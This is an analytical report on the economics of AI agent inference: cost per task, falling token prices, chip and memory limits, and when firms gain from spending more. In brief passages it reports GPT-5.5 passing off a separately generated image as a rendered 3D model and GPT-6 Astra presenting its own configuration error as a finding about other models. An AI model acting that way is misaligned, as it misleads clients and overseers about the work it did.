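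That reading assumes that short and long tasks have the same spread of difficulty, and that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be on their own. Zhao tested the second assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models. In every experiment, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt, but the result still means that a task's total length can make its first steps harder.

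The cost of retrying depends more on how often runs of the same task agree than on whether the failure rate rises or falls. Zhao notes that, in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. METR's data show the same pattern for GPT-5, which always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. If it solves the rest half the time, three attempts per task would solve 62.5% of all the tasks, compared with 87.5% if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. The average cost per success can therefore look low even when no amount of spending on retries would solve a third of the tasks.

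### Fixed spending and fixed scores

Ord and his critics disagree partly because they measure different things. In a note from July 2026, METR lists the main ways to adjust an agent's ability for its cost. One can fix the spending and compare scores, or fix the score and compare spending. The two methods agree if every new model reaches each score for the same fraction of the old price. Scores that only the newest models can reach have no earlier price to compare with.

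The cost of reaching a fixed score usually falls steeply. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which covers 690 office tasks, Qwen3.5 beats GPT-4's 2024 score at about a hundredth of the cost. Ord instead follows the longest time horizon at each date, and the cost of the best available score can rise while the cost of every older score falls. For a company that wants a particular job done, the cost at a fixed score is the relevant measure. A forecaster who reads dates off METR's trend also needs to know what the best score costs when it first appears.

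The cost ratio compares an agent with a person at a fixed score, and it depends heavily on which score that is. Take an optimisation problem on which people charge $10 for each point of improvement, and an agent with sharply diminishing returns:

| Spent on the agent | Points gained | What people would charge | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 30 | $300 | 7% |
| $100 | 45 | $450 | 22% |
| $500 | 50 | $500 | 100% |

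The agent is very cheap for the first 30 points and no better than a person at 50. METR calls the $500 at which the two curves meet the expenditure horizon. It also defines the expenditure saving as the largest difference between what people would charge for the agent's result and what the agent costs:

saving = max over x of (human cost of the agent's score at x − x)

The best of these three budgets is $100, which saves $350. After spending that much, the buyer should stop paying for the agent and hire a person to continue, if a person can take over the agent's work. The saving is a better measure of the agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon is, although METR considers the horizon easier to estimate.

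Time horizons don't fully specify an agent's budget. When METR introduced the expenditure horizon, it argued that this matters little if the agent's performance levels off at well below human cost, but becomes important if the agent is still improving at a cost similar to a person's. METR's standard tasks are in the first group, with agents costing about 3% as much as humans, and the NanoGPT speedrun is in the second.

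### Newer cost data

Newer results on well-specified software work favour the reanalysis. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the gotree program for at most about $3 per hour of estimated human work, or 2.5% of Ord's $120. AISI found that the tokens needed for a success grow no faster than human time, and perhaps more slowly, though this finding too counts only the cheapest successes.

The NanoGPT results are closer to Ord's worry, because agents beat people only at small budgets. Cheaper tokens would not have helped much, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR judged that even a much cheaper set-up would hardly change the budget at which people overtake agents, or the largest speed-up the agents reached. But only the newer models made real improvements, so the range of budgets at which agents are the cheaper choice is growing on this problem too.

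Costs also rise steeply at the very top of the rankings. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research and development tasks and recorded the average cost per attempt, without discounts for cached input. The score is the best of three attempts.

| Model | Best of three | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.790 | $89.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.772 | $16.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.757 | $33.00 |

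Opus 4.7 scored 0.018 higher than GPT-5.5 but cost more than five times as much. Three attempts cost about $270, the price of a little over two hours of human labour at $120 an hour. LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower but cost only about $4 per attempt. Agents therefore look expensive only to someone who needs the top score rather than a slightly lower one. These models are of roughly the same generation, so the figures don't show whether the cost of agents relative to human labour has changed over time.

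Reports of companies spending more on agents than on staff are weaker evidence of rising relative costs than they appear. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026), an April article based on Axios reporting, quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that his team's compute costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees". Some heavy users of coding agents had monthly bills above $150,000. These figures are total spending and don't measure how much work the agents finished. An engineer who runs many agents at once may be getting the work of several people or wasting most of the tokens, so agents could cost much more or much less than people for the same work.

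## Falling prices and limited computing capacity

A result that is too expensive when an agent first achieves it usually gets cheaper quickly. According to the best-supported estimates, the price of a fixed level of ability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Some estimates are far higher, but nearly all of them come from short test questions instead of long agent tasks. Even at low prices, firms may be unable to get enough agents, because the world's chips can generate only a limited number of tokens a second. That capacity more than triples each year, while token use appears to be growing about tenfold a year.

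### Why the same ability gets cheaper

The cost of an answer depends on how many tokens it takes and what each token costs, and both tend to fall. Chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The software that serves a model to many users at once is also improving. In speculative decoding, a common technique, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in a single pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that this triples generation speed but raises a system's total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because the technique doesn't speed up prompt processing.

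Developers also train smaller models to match older, larger ones, often by distillation, and train models to answer in fewer tokens. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score eight months later at about a third of the cost, equivalent to a fivefold fall over a year.

Competition also lowers prices. *The Price of Progress* tries to remove its effect by looking only at open-weight models, which any provider can run, so no provider can charge much more than its costs. After subtracting the falling price of hardware, the researchers attribute a threefold annual fall in prices to better algorithms. Combined with a 30% gain from chips, this accounts for a 3.9-fold fall a year. Overall, prices in their data fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 1.3 to 2.6 for competition and everything else.

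Some of these gains may run out. Providers can cut their profit margins only once, and Epoch AI expects that models below a certain number of parameters can't be good general agents, however well developers distil them.

### Estimates from 5-fold to 900-fold a year

In 2025, Epoch AI analyzed price trends across six benchmarks. For each record score, it identified the cheapest model at each later date that matched or beat it, then fitted an exponential trend to those models' prices per token. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold.

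The fastest rates of price decline are based on very few models. The trend for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA-Diamond uses four models released between May and December 2024, priced at $7.50, $6.00, $2.19 and $0.12 per million tokens. A line fitted to these prices falls about 900-fold a year. Without the cheapest model, Microsoft's small Phi 4, the same calculation gives about 30-fold. Epoch AI warns that developers may train on benchmark questions or with a benchmark in mind, which would make a small model look like a better substitute than it is.

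For MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. This cost depends on how many tokens a model writes as well as the price of each token. The median fall was 73-fold a year. When he gave more weight to the score levels with the most precise trends, the figure rose to about 32,000-fold, mainly because o1 was extremely expensive at one of those levels. Without that level, the weighted figure was 27-fold. The fact that the two medians, 50 and 73, are close is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

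*The Price of Progress* estimates that prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, based on the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. It gives three reasons why its estimate is lower than Epoch AI's. It counts every token that a reasoning model generates, whereas Epoch AI excluded reasoning models. It includes almost ten times as many models per benchmark. It also leaves out the first years of the market, when prices might have fallen unusually fast. The last reason is unconvincing, because Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024, with a median of 200-fold a year.

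The rate of decline also varies with the level of ability. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. In February 2026, Epoch AI settled on a rough figure of 5-fold to 10-fold and noted that its earlier analysis was poor evidence for tasks on which longer outputs help.

All these figures are for a fixed score, so someone who always buys the newest flagship model sees little of the decline. Du (2026) found that token prices for the cheapest tier of models halve about every 1.1 years, but that flagship prices show almost no steady trend. Du attributes this to reasoning models, which cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models.

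### Why agent tasks may get cheaper more slowly

Most of this evidence comes from questions that a model can answer in one response. A small model may match a large one on these questions but still fail on a task with hundreds of steps, where a single mistake can spoil the result. Since heavily distilled models seem more brittle, the cheapest model with a given test score may be a poor replacement for a more expensive one on long tasks.

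Rereading its history can account for most of an agent's bill, so the bill also depends on the price of cached input and how often the agent calls the model. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis gave input three times the weight of output, but an agent may read hundreds of tokens for each one it writes. Where providers charged more for long contexts, the analysis used only the price for the shortest contexts.

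There is little direct evidence on price trends for agents. *The Price of Progress* includes SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but has only 21 prices from 19 models. The average fall looks similar to that on the other benchmarks, but the data are too uncertain to rule out no fall. The hundredfold fall over two years in *WorkBench Revisited* is roughly tenfold a year, but its office tasks are fairly short.

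### How long a costly result takes to become affordable

Suppose a result costs m times what a buyer can pay, and its price falls f-fold each year. After t years it costs m/fᵗ times what the buyer can pay. It becomes affordable when fᵗ = m, so

wait in years = ln(m) / ln(f)

An agent that costs $10,000 an hour and replaces a person paid $100 an hour is 100 times as expensive as that person. If prices fall tenfold a year, the agent will cost the same as the person in ln(100)/ln(10) = 2 years. If prices fall 50-fold a year, this will take ln(100)/ln(50) = 1.2 years. The table gives the wait in years for other cases.

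| Times too expensive | 3-fold fall a year | 5-fold | 10-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of f, the dispute over whether prices fall 10-fold or 50-fold a year has a limited effect on the wait. For a result that is 100 times too expensive, the wait is ten months shorter at 50-fold than at 10-fold. At 3-fold it is more than two years longer than at 10-fold, so the greatest risk for a forecaster is that prices for agent tasks fall much more slowly than prices for test questions.

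The formula also assumes that the price falls at a constant rate. If it falls tenfold in the first year and threefold in each later year, the same result takes 3.1 years to become affordable instead of two.

Inference scaling lengthens the wait between the capability date and the cost date by raising m. If a developer reaches a result early by using ten times more inference compute, the wait grows by ln(10)/ln(f) years, which is one year if prices fall tenfold a year and seven months if they fall 50-fold.

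### Why long contexts strain memory

Falling prices make each agent cheaper to run, but the number that can run at once depends on the chips and on which part of the work limits them.

Arithmetic speed limits how fast chips can process a prompt and fill the cache of intermediate results. Memory speed limits how fast they can generate the answer, because for every new token they have to fetch the model's parameters and the user's whole cache from memory.

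Providers make generation cheaper by serving many users together. The parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, take up about 500 gigabytes in the compressed form Epoch AI assumes. The chips can fetch them once and use them to generate the next token for hundreds of users. But the chips have to fetch a separate cache for each user, because each user's text is different.

A user's cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI calculates that a user with about 8,500 tokens of context has a cache of roughly 265 megabytes. At 128,500 tokens, the same calculation gives 4 gigabytes, so the caches of about 120 such users take up as much memory as the model itself. Longer prompts also require more computation. On a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips, adding users stops raising total output at about 870 users when prompts are 8,000 tokens long, and at about 130 users when they are 25,000 tokens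 long.

Coding agents have far longer prompts than that. *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, uses records of real sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier requests, so the chips can reuse the cache. In an example session built to match the data, the last request took 234,900 tokens from the cache, and the chips had to process only 1,600 new ones.

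Reusing the cache saves a lot of arithmetic, but the cache takes up memory even when the agent is generating nothing, such as while it waits for a test or a search to finish. According to SemiAnalysis, long sessions strain the fast memory attached to the chips, so providers have to move caches to ordinary memory or to disks.

### How many tokens the world's chips can generate

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate. It counted 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6 at a minimum of 35 tokens a second for each user. It estimated that the chips could generate 20 billion output tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, and 500 million with prompts of 128,000. Making prompts 16 times longer therefore cut the estimated capacity about 40-fold.

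The estimate could be too high or too low. Epoch AI calculated it from the chips' specifications, then adjusted the result to fit 111 measured runs because the unadjusted calculation overstated real performance about fivefold on average. It also treated every request as new, which makes the low figure too pessimistic for agents that reuse their caches. But Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, and the same chips would generate fewer tokens with a larger model.

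Epoch AI found that the chips' total arithmetic speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and their total memory speed 4.1-fold. For a fixed model and prompt length, it estimated that inference capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, the slower of the two rates.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a faster rate. Capacity for agent work rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power rose 2.6-fold. The new figure comes from a different measure because Epoch AI now rates chips for inference by their memory and their communication with each other as well as by arithmetic speed (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined those ratings with chip sales.

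The change from 3.4 to 4.6 therefore doesn't show that chip production sped up. Computing power grew 2.6-fold in the later year, more slowly than in the earlier trend, but each unit of it came with about 1.8 times as much capacity for agent work. The 4.6-fold figure is probably more relevant for long agent sessions, since memory often limits them. However, it covers only one year, and memory may not keep improving at that pace.

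Epoch AI's figures suggest that growth in total computing power will slow. The total from all chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to 2.5-fold a year too.

### Whether demand is growing faster than supply

Nobody measures demand for tokens directly, so Epoch AI used several proxies. The number of tokens Google processes grew about tenfold in a year, and the technology newsletter Exponential View estimated the same growth for all providers combined. Its total was about 5 billion tokens a second, including input tokens.

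That total is well within the estimated capacity. If users send eight input tokens for each output token, about 560 million of the 5 billion tokens are output, compared with a capacity of 20 billion. If every request had a 128,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, about 40 million would be output, compared with a capacity of 500 million.

Epoch AI's warning of a shortage depends heavily on how fast demand and capacity grow. Suppose demand starts at a tenth of capacity and grows tenfold a year. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, demand catches up in 2.1 years (ln(10)/ln(10/3.4)). If capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, it takes three years.

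Epoch AI's other calculation suggests that a shortage could come sooner. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as many tokens as staff at Meta or Apple reportedly use or are allowed to use, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Most of that range exceeds the capacity for very long prompts. But the calculation extends the habits of two rich technology companies to about 14 million engineers, so it is a better guide to what demand could become than to current demand.

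The tenfold growth figures have several weaknesses. They combine short search summaries from small models with long reasoning from large ones, and they don't show how prompt lengths have changed. Providers also changed their prices during the period, so some of the growth came from cheaper tokens. The figures count tokens that providers delivered, so they can't exceed what the providers' systems could supply. If delivered tokens grew tenfold while the chips' capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, providers must have had idle chips, used smaller models or improved their software. The same options could let them serve more users in future without adding chips at the same rate.

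Better efficiency can lower demand by letting smaller models take over existing work, but it also raises demand because cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile. Epoch AI thinks demand for large models is probably outgrowing supply, though it calls its estimates highly uncertain, and events in 2026 are consistent with that view.

### Quotas, rental prices and memory chips

In late March 2026, some heavy users of Claude reported using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic told subscribers they would reach their limits faster at peak hours. Anthropic also stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions, and had earlier lowered Claude's default reasoning setting in its coding product.

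Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, told the magazine that flat rates work badly for AI because ten times as much use costs the provider about ten times as much. Companies can raise prices, but Heim thought they preferred usage limits, which let everyone keep some access. Companies can also send easy questions to cheaper models, as ChatGPT does by default. A subscriber may therefore pay the same price for less computation, which a chart of token prices would not show.

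Companies also move chips to the work they value most. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, as the number of developers using its coding agent each week rose to 4 million. Epoch AI expects companies generally to reserve their largest models for productive work such as coding and to move everyday users to smaller ones. Those users may not end up with less capable models than they have now, because next year's small models may match today's large ones.

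Scarcity had also raised chip prices. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% during 2026, and attributed the increase mostly to purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had agreed to rent all of one xAI data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year.

A rise of this size slows the fall in the cost of a given level of ability but doesn't reverse it. Suppose costs normally fall tenfold a year, including the usual 30% gain from chips. If chip rental prices instead rose 30% every year, costs would fall 10/(1.3 × 1.3) = 5.9-fold a year. A result 100 times too expensive would become affordable in 2.6 years instead of two.

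The pressure may have eased later in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, up from about $3 billion in the first, so it had far more capacity than during the spring shortage. Claude Fable 5.2's 20% cut in the price of output also suggests less pressure, although competition or a more efficient model could explain it equally well.

Memory chips are a separate bottleneck. Heim said in the spring that they were in short supply, that AI chips would take much of what was available, and that the few companies able to build new memory factories were fully booked. Heim expected the shortage to raise memory prices and make smartphones more expensive the following year. The shortage matters especially for agents because their long contexts need a lot of memory.

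### Why cheap agents can still be scarce

Epoch AI's low estimate of 500 million output tokens a second is enough for about 14 million agents generating text at once, each at 35 tokens a second and with a very long context. Growth of 3.4-fold to 4.6-fold over a year raises that to between 49 and 66 million. If the other 60% of the world's computing power were equally suitable, an assumption that overstates what older chips can do, the total would be 120 to 165 million.

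The world has about 30 million software engineers. If each wanted ten agents working at once, they would need 300 million agents, before counting demand from other professions. The same chips also have to run chatbots, search summaries and video generators, and Heim cites reports that AI companies use around 60% of their computing power for research and development. Reusing caches and sharing chips while some agents wait for tools would increase the number of agents the chips could run, but using models larger than Kimi K2.6 would reduce it.

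An agent can be cheap to run. At Kimi K2.6's price of $4 per million output tokens, an agent writing continuously at 35 tokens a second uses about 50 cents of output tokens an hour. Input tokens cost extra, but the total could still be far below a human's hourly wage.

Electricity, rather than chips, can limit how many agents run at once. Artificial Analysis now measures how many coding agents a system can run per megawatt while each still responds fast enough to be useful. Where power is short, the maximum number of agents is that figure multiplied by the available megawatts, so cheaper tokens allow more agents only if the savings come from using less power per agent.

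For a while, the leading developers can expand their computing power faster than world supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as total supply. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its yearly spending on chips and data centres every year, and that spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

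When chips limit the number of agents, a low cost of running one doesn't guarantee a low price. Suppose an agent costs $4 an hour to run and in that hour does work a person would charge $120 for. At $4, firms want 300 million agents, but the chips can run only 50 million. Providers can keep the price at $4 and ration access, or raise it until firms want only 50 million. If that price were $60, an agent would still cost half as much as a person, but five-sixths of the agents firms wanted at $4 would not be running.

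## When organisations gain from buying more inference

Even when agents are cheap and available, a firm saves money only if their work passes its checks often enough. The human time lost to a failure usually costs far more than the tokens, so buying more inference per task can pay for itself even if it raises the success rate by only a few percentage points. But agents still can't complete most freelance projects to a professional standard. Firms' token bills have grown quickly, but they are a poor measure of how much useful work the tokens produced.

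### The cost of trying an agent first

Suppose a firm gives a task to an agent, has an employee check the result, and has a person do the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is

a + v + (1 − p) × H

Here a is the cost of the agent's compute, v is the cost of checking, p is the probability that the agent succeeds, and H is the cost of having a person do the task. The firm pays a and v every time, but H only after a failure. This assumes for now that the check catches every bad result.

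Take a task that costs $240 when a person does it (two hours at $120 an hour) and $40 to check. With some invented success rates, the expected costs are:

| Compute per task | Success rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | 50% | $167 |
| $22 | 70% | $134 |
| $72 | 80% | $160 |

The middle budget is the cheapest. Going from $7 to $22 costs $15 more and avoids the $240 human cost in another 20% of cases, which saves $48. Going from $22 to $72 costs $50 more and saves only $24. In general, more compute pays as long as

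added success probability × H > added compute cost

The cost of checking doesn't appear in this rule because the firm pays it at every budget. It does affect whether to use the agent at all, since using it makes sense only if a + v is less than p × H. At the $22 budget, the agent has to succeed more than 26% of the time to be worth using.

The same gain in success is worth less on cheaper tasks. If a person would charge $24 for a task, raising the success rate by 20 percentage points saves $4.80, which doesn't cover the extra $15. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. The potential savings in these fields are large, but the top scores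 so far are only 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. The models' safety filters lower both scores somewhat by blocking some of the tasks.

### Errors that the check misses

A bad result that passes the check saves the firm the cost of redoing the work but causes a loss later. If u is the probability of such an error and L is the loss, the expected cost becomes

a + v + (1 − p) × H + u × (L − H)

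Suppose each undetected error costs $2,400, ten times the price of the task, and that errors become rarer as the agent uses more compute:

| Compute per task | Undetected errors | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | 8% | $340 |
| $22 | 5% | $242 |
| $72 | 3% | $225 |

The first two budgets now have a higher total cost than the $240 for a person, and the largest budget has the lowest. Going from $22 to $72 still saves $24 in repeated work, and it now also saves $43 in undetected errors, so the extra $50 is worth spending. These figures favour the person because they assume that people never make such errors.

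Extra compute can make undetected errors more common if a firm uses it to retry a task until a result passes a weak test.

Much therefore depends on the checker, and AI checkers can be very lenient. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge built to decide whether a client would accept a piece of freelance work. The researchers set its threshold to match human evaluators on older models. When tested on GPT-5.5, which was not one of those models, the judge accepted 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every project that the humans did, only about a third of the projects it accepted met the human standard. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share was at most 44%.

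One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a quick check can miss errors. The client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured model and an attractive picture made separately with an image generator. A checker has to open the 3D file to notice this, and the judge was poor at using 3D software.

### What checking costs on professional tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study of real professional work, uses the same expected-cost formula. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and include producing legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared each model's result with a professional's without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional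 on 47.6% of these tasks. The scores date from 2025, so they understate what current models can do.

On average, a person took nearly seven hours and cost $361 per task. Checking a model's result took 109 minutes and cost $86. The table shows the expected cost of trying each OpenAI model once, calculated from these averages and the study's cost ratios.

| Model | Results preferred to the professional's | Compute per task | Expected cost |
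|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 |

GPT-4o's compute cost less than a five-thousandth of the professional's pay, but trying it first would have lost money. Trying GPT-5 first saved 15%, even though checking its work cost more than 100 times as much as the compute. Each extra percentage point of success saves $3.61, so a firm could have spent almost six times as much on GPT-5's compute and still come out ahead if that raised the success rate by just over one point.

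Patwardhan and colleagues roughly varied the compute by running o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and results improved as effort rose. They also told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting. It did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its success rate rose by 5 percentage points. By the formula, that gain is worth about $18 a task.

They also calculated the expected cost of retrying after each failure, with no limit on attempts. It is (a + v)/p, or about $222 for GPT-5. This estimate is probably too low, because agents often fail the same task every time. But a professional would probably adjust the instructions after seeing what went wrong, and the second check might be quicker than the first.

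The calculation is also unfavourable to the models in one respect, because it assumes that a person redoes every task on which the professional's version was better. When experts reviewed GPT-5's losing results, they most often judged the work acceptable but not as good. They rated about 3% of the losses, or just under 2% of all tasks, as catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A firm that skipped the check would save $86 a task, but the catastrophic results alone would cancel that saving if each cost more than about $4,700.

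### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, which the Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and web apps. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work.

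The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects at this standard when the test came out. Within eight months Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of that rise may come from a better harness. The newer agents can operate more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticises each result until it accepts one or the budget runs out.

The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. It reports that the critic lets extra budget improve the work, but it has not yet carefully studied larger budgets. The scores therefore don't show whether Fable 5 would have completed more projects with $500 each, or how many it would have completed with $50.

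The projects cost $600 on average. If a client tried Fable 5 first on all of them, its 15.8% success rate would save about $95 per project in freelancers' fees. That is less than the $150 cap, even before counting the cost of checking the agent's work, so trying the agent on every project would save money only if it usually spent well under the cap. A client who could predict which projects suit an agent would do much better.

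Task length is a poor predictor of agents' success. On these projects, success was flat or rose slightly with the time a person needed, so the Center for AI Safety rejected time horizons as a way to summarise the results. The agents still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Patwardhan and colleagues, however, found that success fell with length on their office tasks. A time horizon measured on software may therefore help somewhat in predicting how agents perform on spreadsheets, but very little in predicting how they perform on animation.

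### One organisation's own work

Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. Researchers gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. Mantell and Stewart mention no comparison of different inference budgets.

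In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee, but their work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. More inference could have helped if Astra had used it to investigate the missing answers, but a larger budget doesn't by itself lead an agent to check its results.

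Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard for employees.

Work that fails can still save time if a person can repair it. If a draft saves a share s of the human work, trying the agent first is worthwhile when

a + v < s × H

With the earlier $22 budget, the draft has to save more than 26% of the person's time. A draft that scores 65% may save less than 65% of that time, because the model may have met the easier requirements. Finding and fixing the mistakes in a cluttered chart can take longer than drawing a new one.

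Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that step in their own work.

### What firms spend

Official business surveys, such as the US Census Bureau's, mainly show how many firms use AI at all. A firm where a few people draft emails with a chatbot can count the same as one whose agents write most of its software. Spending data shows the difference better, and indicates that heavy use is concentrated in very few firms. According to data SemiAnalysis cites from Ramp, a corporate card provider, customers at the 99th percentile spend almost $90,000 a year per employee on AI, while those at the 90th spend about $7,300.

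Token use is also growing fast at some large companies outside the technology industry. *‘Pretty Crazy’ Token Usage Is Testing Bosses’ Bet on AI* reports that it rose 500% in six months at Royal Bank of Canada. At Cisco, a third of employees use an internal chatbot every day.

Meta has published no comparable figures, but an employee built a leaderboard of token use that covered its roughly 85,000 workers. Fortune (2026) reported in April that these workers used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. At $5 per million tokens, the lowest standard price for Claude Opus 4.6, that rate of use would cost about $42,000 per employee a year. The real bill was probably lower, because agents mostly reread text from the cache, which costs much less.

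A widely repeated figure for Apple is weaker evidence. Saleem's *Apple Is Now Penalizing Its Internal Teams That Don’t Use Enough AI* reports an anecdote that global sourcing teams, which deal with suppliers, have a daily budget of up to $300 for Claude. The anecdote isn't about engineers, and the budget doesn't show how much the teams actually spend.

Several firms have since tried to cut back. According to ITPro, Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then limited what each user could spend. Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks after non-engineers ran up large bills on work such as converting files. OpenAI, however, seems willing to let some of its researchers use $7,000 of tokens a day. This difference fits the expected-cost rule, since a small improvement in an expensive researcher's work can be worth thousands of dollars, while converting a file is worth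 almost nothing.

### Why token counts overstate useful work

Some of this spending happened because firms rewarded employees for using tokens. Fortune reported that some Meta employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. One user's tokens would have cost more than $1.4 million at list price. A May article in Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon told staff token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several said they thought managers were watching it anyway. The article cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to raise it.

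Microsoft also had a leaderboard. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* found very senior engineers among the top five users, although people at that level had generally written little code before. Vice-presidents who spend much of their day in meetings were in the top 20. They may have been running agents productively between meetings, but their token counts could have been just as high if they had left an agent repeating itself.

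A firm could instead divide its spending by the number of results that people accept, but this average can hide how much the additional results cost. Suppose a team spends $10,000 one month and gets 500 accepted results, then spends $30,000 the next month and gets 580. The average cost per accepted result rises from $20 to about $52, still far below the $240 the firm would pay a person for each one. But the additional 80 results cost $250 each, so the firm would have done better to stop earlier and pay people for the rest.

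Meta may have been partly paying for training data when its engineers used tokens that appeared wasted. One person quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer believes that the company wanted records of its engineers' sessions to train its next coding model, though nobody said so openly.

### Whether spending more raises output

Larger inference budgets often raise benchmark scores, as AISI found in experiments with agents. GDPval found that more reasoning effort also improved professional documents. There is much less evidence from inside firms, because the published spending figures don't come with measurements of what the extra tokens produced. Firms that spend the most may be more productive because of AI, or they may have more money and more work that suits agents.

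A better test would randomly assign different token budgets to similar workers and compare what they finish. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closest, but it varied the model instead of the budget. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what the others achieved in eight.

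At $120 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $432, so a firm would gain from using Fable 5 here if it added less than that to the bill. This was a pilot on one task where people could measure every improvement by timing the script, so the saving may be smaller on work that is harder to judge. The pilot still shows why an agent that never finishes the job alone can be worth a larger budget, if the human time saved is worth more than the extra spending.

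Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues against rationing tokens at all. He writes that a firm can correct overspending in the next quarter but can't recover from being left behind. This is a reasonable argument for letting people experiment with tasks where p is still unknown, but a poor one for continuing to spend once the results are known. Cohen is also not a neutral adviser, since he runs a company called AI Economics. In his own example, the business not only bought tokens but also replaced several marketing jobs that paid $60,000 with one that paid far more.

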